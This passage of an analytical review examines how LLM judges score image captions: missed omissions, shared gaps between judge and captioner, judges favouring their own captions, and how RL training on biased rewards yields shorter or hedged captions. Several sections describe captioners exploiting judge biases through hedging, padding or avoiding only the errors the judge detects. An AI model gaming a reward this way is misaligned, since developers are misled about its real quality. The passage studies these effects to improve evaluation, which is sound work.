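Kan and colleagues chose this weight because they expect short captions to suffer mainly from omissions and long ones mainly from hallucinations. But the weight on coverage falls from half at a length of 20 to about 0.1% at 40 and practically zero at 100. The term meant to detect omissions therefore has almost no effect on the score for the long captions that modern models write.

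Kan and colleagues did test omissions, using the artwork descriptions that Ananthram and colleagues had collected. MSD-Score matched the students' judgments of which description had fewer omissions in 62.1% of cases, compared with 47.0% for CLIPScore. Its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.219 for both omissions and mistakes. These descriptions are long, so the result for omissions probably comes from the other parts of the score. The students had worked from an expert's description, so this test of a reference-free method still depended on a human reference.

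The names of MSD-Score's two terms, support and coverage, can also mislead. On captions with one planted falsehood, the support term alone scored the true caption higher only 28% of the time on the easier half of the test and 19% on the harder half. The coverage term did so 61% and 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The two terms therefore can't serve as separate measures of hallucination and omission. The method produces heatmaps of doubtful words, which could help with verification, but it doesn't list missing facts.

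A high correlation with human ratings would not show that a judge detects omissions. Suppose people take off one point for each hallucination and one for each omission, and the two counts vary equally and independently between captions. A judge that counts hallucinations perfectly but detects no omissions would have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the human ratings. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 50 on the scale used above, which is higher than VC-Inspector's 42.6. Finding out whether a judge detects omissions requires testing it on captions with known facts missing.

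### Shared gaps

A list written by a model may omit the same facts as the caption it is meant to check. People also miss things, but if the judge and the captioner are the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may miss the same things.

Suppose an image has 100 facts worth stating. The captioner states 60 of them, and the judge's list also has 60. The value of the list depends on how much the two overlap:

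| | The two choose independently | The two notice the same things |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in both the caption and the list | 36 | 54 |
| Omitted facts that the list contains | 24 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Apparent recall of the caption | 60% | 90% |

The caption's true recall is 60% in both cases. With the second list, the judge would find only a quarter as many omissions, and the caption would look much better than it is. A longer list would not fix this if the extra facts were also ones the captioner tends to mention.

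No experiment discussed here has tested this directly by comparing the facts missing from a model's captions with those missing from its own lists. The reference-free run in *ClaimDiff-RL* comes closest, because Gemini wrote the checklists for captions by a model that had learned from Gemini. Gaps shared by the captions and checklists may explain part of the 45% fall in omissions, but so may the instruction to ignore minor details. For training, *ClaimDiff-RL* also used Gemini both to write the references and to judge the captions, so no human list could supply the missing facts.

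There is better evidence that model-written lists are incomplete. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written checklists for grading text with human ones. The best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, and some methods missed nearly half of the critical ones even though their checklists averaged more than 13 items. In one example, the user's request was impossible, and the human checklist required the answer to say so. The model's checklist instead required specific software libraries. The judge then penalised a correct refusal for "missing code" and rewarded an answer with an invented solution. The worry is that a checklist and an answer can share a gap, as they did here, where both were written as if the task were possible. But this is one example about code, and the overall figures don't show whether the missing criteria were also missing from the answers.

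Other studies show that models share errors when they verify. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was largest for models from the same provider or family as the judge. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions on which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the image. These cases show that models can share errors about images, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

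Using several judges is a natural response, but it helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine judges was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

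These figures are for the models' verdicts. Combining several models' lists might work better than combining their votes, because the boy would be on the combined list if even one model mentioned him, whereas a vote succeeds only if a majority is right. A combined list would also contain more false and trivial details, which the judge would have to remove, and it would still lack anything that all the models overlook.

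The worry about shared gaps may also be partly exaggerated. A captioner omits some facts because it can't detect them and others because space is limited or they seem unimportant. The same model might well include the latter if asked to list everything it could see. Models produced such lists well from medical transcripts, though a photograph is harder to search. A self-written list is least likely to help with small, hidden or unusual things that the model doesn't recognise.

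An experiment with two models from different developers could measure this. People would first list the facts worth stating in each image. Each model would then write a caption and, separately, a list of such facts, with both lists the same fixed length. If each model's list contained fewer of its own caption's omissions than the other model's list did, each model would have its own gaps, which a judge from another developer could help fill. If both lists missed mostly the same omissions, changing the judge would not help, and the evaluator would need a person or a different kind of tool.

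### Combining models with some human work

Checking a model-written reference takes a person less time than writing one. In *No Free Labels*, average agreement was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed as correct, and 0.46 with no reference. The researchers concluded that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it.

That conclusion may not carry over to omissions in captions. An expert can confirm that everything in a model's caption is true without noticing that it leaves out the boy on the crate. Checking a draft this way makes it more reliable for verifying claims but doesn't supply the facts it omits. A reviewer could instead write down the most important facts before reading the draft, then add any that it lacks.

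Even a small human contribution may help. The method with the best recall in *RubricBench* started from broad criteria chosen by people, which the researchers think probably explains its lead, but it still missed almost half of the human criteria. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports that model-written grading criteria have so far fallen short of expert ones. In the comparisons it cites, the models wrote the criteria without seeing a reference solution. It is still unknown whether expert review can close the gap at an acceptable cost.

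## Effects on model rankings and on training

Developers mostly use a judge's output to rank captioning models or as the reward when training one. Both uses depend on comparisons between captions, so missed errors can do a lot of harm if the judge misses more of them in one style of caption than in another, but little if it misses them evenly.

### When an undercount changes the order

Suppose two hypothetical models each caption images that have 19 facts worth stating. The terse model's captions each include 14 of those facts and one false claim, for a total of six errors (five omissions and one hallucination). The detailed model's captions each include 17 of the facts, 20 true but minor details and three false claims, for a total of five errors (two omissions and three hallucinations).

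| What the judge reports | Terse model | Detailed model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every real error | 6.0 | 5.0 | detailed |
| 60% of both kinds of error | 3.6 | 3.0 | detailed |
| 60% of hallucinations, 20% of omissions | 1.6 | 2.2 | terse |
| 60% of both kinds, plus 5% of true claims | 4.3 | 4.9 | terse |

A judge that misses 40% of errors of every type lowers both models' totals but keeps their order. A judge without a reference may miss mostly omissions, which helps the terse model because it has more of them. A judge that relies too heavily on its reference may flag true claims as errors, which hurts the detailed model because it makes more true claims. Either judge can therefore put the two models in the wrong order.

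If the judge raises no false alarms, the order of the two models reverses when its detection rate for omissions falls below two-thirds of its rate for hallucinations. In the 160-image diagnostic in *ClaimDiff-RL*, removing the human caption left 64% of the reported hallucinations and 55% of the reported omissions. If the judge had detected both kinds of error equally well with the caption, then without the caption its detection rate for omissions would be 86% of its rate for hallucinations, which is too high to reverse the order of these two models. But these percentages come from a single captioner and could differ for a captioner with a different style.

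Some judges also prefer long answers for their length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, of 15 judges tested, the cheap ones strongly preferred wordy text and the most capable ones showed no such preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the preference varies between model families. If a judge keeps choosing the model that gives more detail, comparisons alone can't show whether the cause is a preference for length or a real difference in quality.

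### Single captions and whole models

Cheng, Song and colleagues measured how much a reference changes a ranking of captioning models. For *CapArena* (2025), graduate students made 6,522 comparisons, each between two detailed captions of the same photograph. The captions came from 14 models and people. GPT-4o judged the same pairs from the photograph, with and without a human description of it. The table shows how often each method agreed with the students, and how closely its ranking of the 14 models matched theirs.

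| Method | Same choice on single pairs | Kendall's tau for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a reference | 62.8% | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | 62.7% | 0.846 |
| METEOR (word overlap with the reference) | 57.6% | 0.582 |
| VDC-Score (questions based on the reference) | 55.7% | 0.736 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.582 |

The reference made no difference on individual pairs of descriptions and slightly improved the ranking of models. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so the tau values mean that GPT-4o disagreed with the students on the order of nine pairs of models when it had no reference and seven when it had one. The difference of two pairs could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the reference clears up details the judge is unsure of, and they give the judge a reference in the automatic benchmark they built from these results.

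The effect may be small partly because each judgement involved two captions. If only one caption mentions a boy on a crate, the judge has a reason to look for him even without a human reference, so that caption partly serves as a reference for the other. A human reference could matter more when a judge scores captions one at a time.

The table also shows that a metric's agreement with the students on single captions doesn't reliably predict how well it ranks models. METEOR matched the students' choices slightly more often than VDC-Score did, yet ranked the models much less accurately. Its mistakes tend to favour the same models, so they don't average out. Its estimates of a model's win rate were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

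Adding more captions can't correct a consistent preference of this kind. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows this with written answers to users' requests. Five judge models, working without references, compared answers from nine systems on which people had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both ranked the systems almost as people did, with a tau of 0.89, but GPT-6 Luna had a tau of only 0.17. The human vote showed a clear gap between the systems in 23 pairs. Haiku reliably matched the human result on 22 of them with 25 verdicts, while Luna failed to do so on 16, even with 100 verdicts. The votes record what users liked, so they don't prove that Luna was wrong. But changing the judge altered this ranking far more than adding a reference altered the one in CapArena.

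### Judges that favour their own captions

A ranking is especially doubtful when the judge is one of the models being ranked. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human references and once without.

A model may give its own captions high scores simply because they are good. To allow for this, Koyama and colleagues compared each model's score for its own captions with the average score that all 12 judges gave them, after adjusting for how generous each judge was and how widely it spread its scores. They measured the difference in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the model scored its own captions above the average.

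| Judge | Self-preference with references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |

All 12 models had positive self-preference scores both with and without references, so references did not remove the bias. Self-preference was lower with references for four judges, including GPT-4o, and higher for at least six, including Gemini. In one case, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed pieces of wood and no people.

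Changes in the self-preference score between settings are hard to interpret because the score depends on how much the judges differ from each other. If references bring the other 11 judges closer together, Gemini's score rises even if it favours its own captions by as many points as before. A single unusual judge can also distort the score. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5 raises Qwen's score with references from 0.49 to 0.93. It is safest not to expect a reference to stop a judge from favouring its own captions. Combining judges worked better, as a weighted average of five models had a self-preference score of only 0.15. Its agreement with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one set of captions and slightly lower on another.

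### Why missed omissions lead to shorter captions

Training can amplify a judge's bias, because the captioner changes in response to it. Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the captioner writes eight captions of each image, and training compares each caption's reward with the average of the eight. An undercount of errors therefore cancels out if it affects all eight equally, as it does in a ranking, but not if it depends on what the captions leave out.

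Suppose the captioner could add a detail that has a probability q of being true and would be worth stating if it were. Let h be the expected penalty for a false claim and o the expected penalty for an omission, each allowing for the chance that the judge misses the error. Stating the detail costs (1 − q) × h on average, and leaving it out costs q × o. Stating it is better only if:

q > h ÷ (h + o)

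If false claims and omissions carry equal penalties, a captioner scores best by stating every detail that is more than 50% likely to be true. If the judge notices omissions only a third as often as false claims, that threshold rises to 75%, and the captioner does better to leave out a detail that is 70% likely to be true. Training on such a judge's scores should produce shorter and safer captions even if the judge does not favor short ones.

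### Four rewards for the same captioner

*ClaimDiff-RL* compares four rewards for training the same captioner on the same 10,000 images with the same settings. Two are overall scores from 0 to 10, one from a judge with a reference caption and one from a judge without it. The other two come from a judge that lists the differences between the candidate caption and a reference, checks each difference against the image, and records any error in either caption.

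The error-based rewards give each error a weight for its severity. The default weights are 1 for a lapse of style, 1.25 for a missing detail and 1.6 for a false statement. Let C be the total weight of the candidate's errors, R the total weight of the reference's errors, D the number of differences, and w the largest weight, 1.6. Then:

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (C − R) ÷ (w × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − C ÷ (w × D)

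The formula for the relative reward limits the fraction (C − R) ÷ (w × D) to between −1 and 1. A relative reward above one half means that the candidate's errors are less serious in total than the reference's. The actor-only reward ("actor" is the usual term for the model in training) doesn't count the reference's errors, but it still depends on the reference, which helps determine the differences that the judge considers. If the judge finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, so that an empty or vague caption can't get the maximum reward.

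The market stall example shows how these rewards treat a less detailed caption. The candidate and the reference differ on seven points. The candidate invents the hat and the bicycle and omits the sign and the boy. The reference invents the dog and omits the apron and the scales. The table assumes that the judge records all seven correctly and grades the omissions as missing details.

| Version of the candidate | D | C | R | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
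|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 7 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Without the hat and the bicycle | 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Without the apron and the scales either | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Removing the invented details raises both rewards, but removing the two true details as well lowers them to slightly below their original values. The actor-only reward falls even though the judge lists no new errors, because the same errors now count against three differences instead of five. The formulas therefore discourage leaving out true details, though they could also encourage a captioner to pad its text with trivial ones.

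Captioners can also avoid explicit errors by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one hedging phrase, such as "possibly" or "seems", per 90 words and cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional one. Without this penalty, a captioner trained with the relative reward used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words instead of 0.89.

### Fewer false statements, more omissions

Training on overall scores quickly reduced hallucinations but increased omissions and made captions much shorter. Both side effects were strongest when the judge had no reference. With the relative reward, captions stayed longest and omissions stayed low. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions.

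Both prompts for overall scores include an instruction to penalise hallucinations more than omissions, which alone would encourage caution. This may explain part of the gap between the overall scores and the error-based rewards, although those rewards also give false statements more weight. It can't explain why the captions became shorter without a reference, because both prompts contain the same instruction.

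Developers can adjust the balance between hallucinations and omissions by changing the weights in the relative reward. Equal weights led to 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 omissions per caption. Weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 led to 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 omissions, or one more omission for every two hallucinations avoided. An evaluator who overlooked most omissions would notice the drop in hallucinations but not the rise in omissions.

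The fall in hallucinations may overstate the real improvement, because Gemini wrote the training references and judged the captions both during training and in the diagnostic. The captioner may have learned to avoid only the errors that Gemini detects.

### A check with a different judge

The CAPability benchmark provides a more independent test. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 1,000 images for each of nine features, such as colour, position and visible text. Each image has a human-checked label for one feature. For the number of objects, for instance, the label gives the count of one kind of object. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a caption gets the labelled feature right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it. Precision is the percentage of captions mentioning the feature that get it right. Recall is the percentage of all captions that get it right,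 so omissions lower a captioner's recall.

The table gives the average F1 score over the nine features and the scores for three of them.

| Reward used in training | Average | Kind of object | Number of objects | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Overall score with a reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 66.3 |
| Overall score without a reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 67.3 |
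| Relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 67.0 |
| Actor-only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 65.5 |

Training on overall scores made the captions worse by this measure, by 1.6 points with a reference and 3.7 without one. Object counting declined most, perhaps because a wrong number is easier to notice and penalise than a missing one. Only the relative reward raised the average.

The captioners whose captions included less still improved at answering questions about images. The average score on five such tests rose from 58.2 before this training to 61.3 with the overall score and a reference, 60.1 with the overall score alone, 63.5 with the relative reward and 60.7 with the actor-only reward. The lower caption scores therefore seem to reflect what the captions mentioned rather than what the captioners could recognise.

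Adding a reference to the overall score raised the CAPability result by 2.1 points, and replacing that score with the relative reward raised it by another 3.6. Similarly, on the clinical notes, the list of facts brought part of the benefit and separate verdicts brought more. But *ClaimDiff-RL* reports only one training run for each reward, so some of these differences could be due to chance. No run used a judge that listed and checked errors without a reference, so the results don't show whether verified counts alone would have prevented the loss.

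### A second training experiment

In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a captioner with and without reference captions. Their judge gives separate scores for correctness, completeness and writing. When the judge is given a reference, which is also written by a model, it has to check apparent omissions against the image before counting them. The table shows results on DecapBench, a test of detailed image captions.

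| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Judge has the image and a reference | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Judge has only the image | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Judge has both, but completeness doesn't count | 87.9 | 55.3 |

When the judge had no reference, training raised precision but lowered recall, the same tradeoff as in *ClaimDiff-RL*. Recall was even lower than when the judge had a reference but its completeness score didn't count. The completeness score evidently did little to prevent omissions when the judge had no outside list of facts.

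The pattern did not hold for video, where training improved the captions even without references, though by less than with them. A measure of how much the captions covered rose from 71.7 to 76.2 after training without references and to 83.0 after training with them.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can guide a captioner well beyond the reference's own quality. They treat it as a random sample of the facts in the image. If there are N such facts, of which the reference states m and the caption c, the chance that the caption covers the whole reference is:

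c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

If a reference states three of an image's twelve facts, a caption that states seven of the twelve has a 16% chance of including all three, and a caption that states nine has a 38% chance. Stating more facts improves this chance whatever the size of the reference. The calculation assumes that the reference's facts are a random sample. If references never mention a church tower, for example, a captioner gains nothing by mentioning it.

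Their results offer some support for this. When they used the trained captioner to write new references and repeated the training from the same starting model, recall rose from 58.8 to 60.9, while precision fell from 87.8 to 86.4. The final captions were also much longer than those from four leading models, averaging 1,511 words compared with 351 to 497. *CapRL++* (2026) warns that captioners can exploit a judge's preference for long captions as well as for short ones.

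Such long captions also complicate the human evaluation of VCap. Captions from the five models served as references for one another on 500 images. A judge proposed errors, and people confirmed 4,137 omissions for VCap and 7,997 for GPT-5.4. A shorter caption lacks many of the facts in a 1,500-word one and contains few that the longer one lacks, so this comparison favours the longest captions whether or not a reader wants the extra detail.
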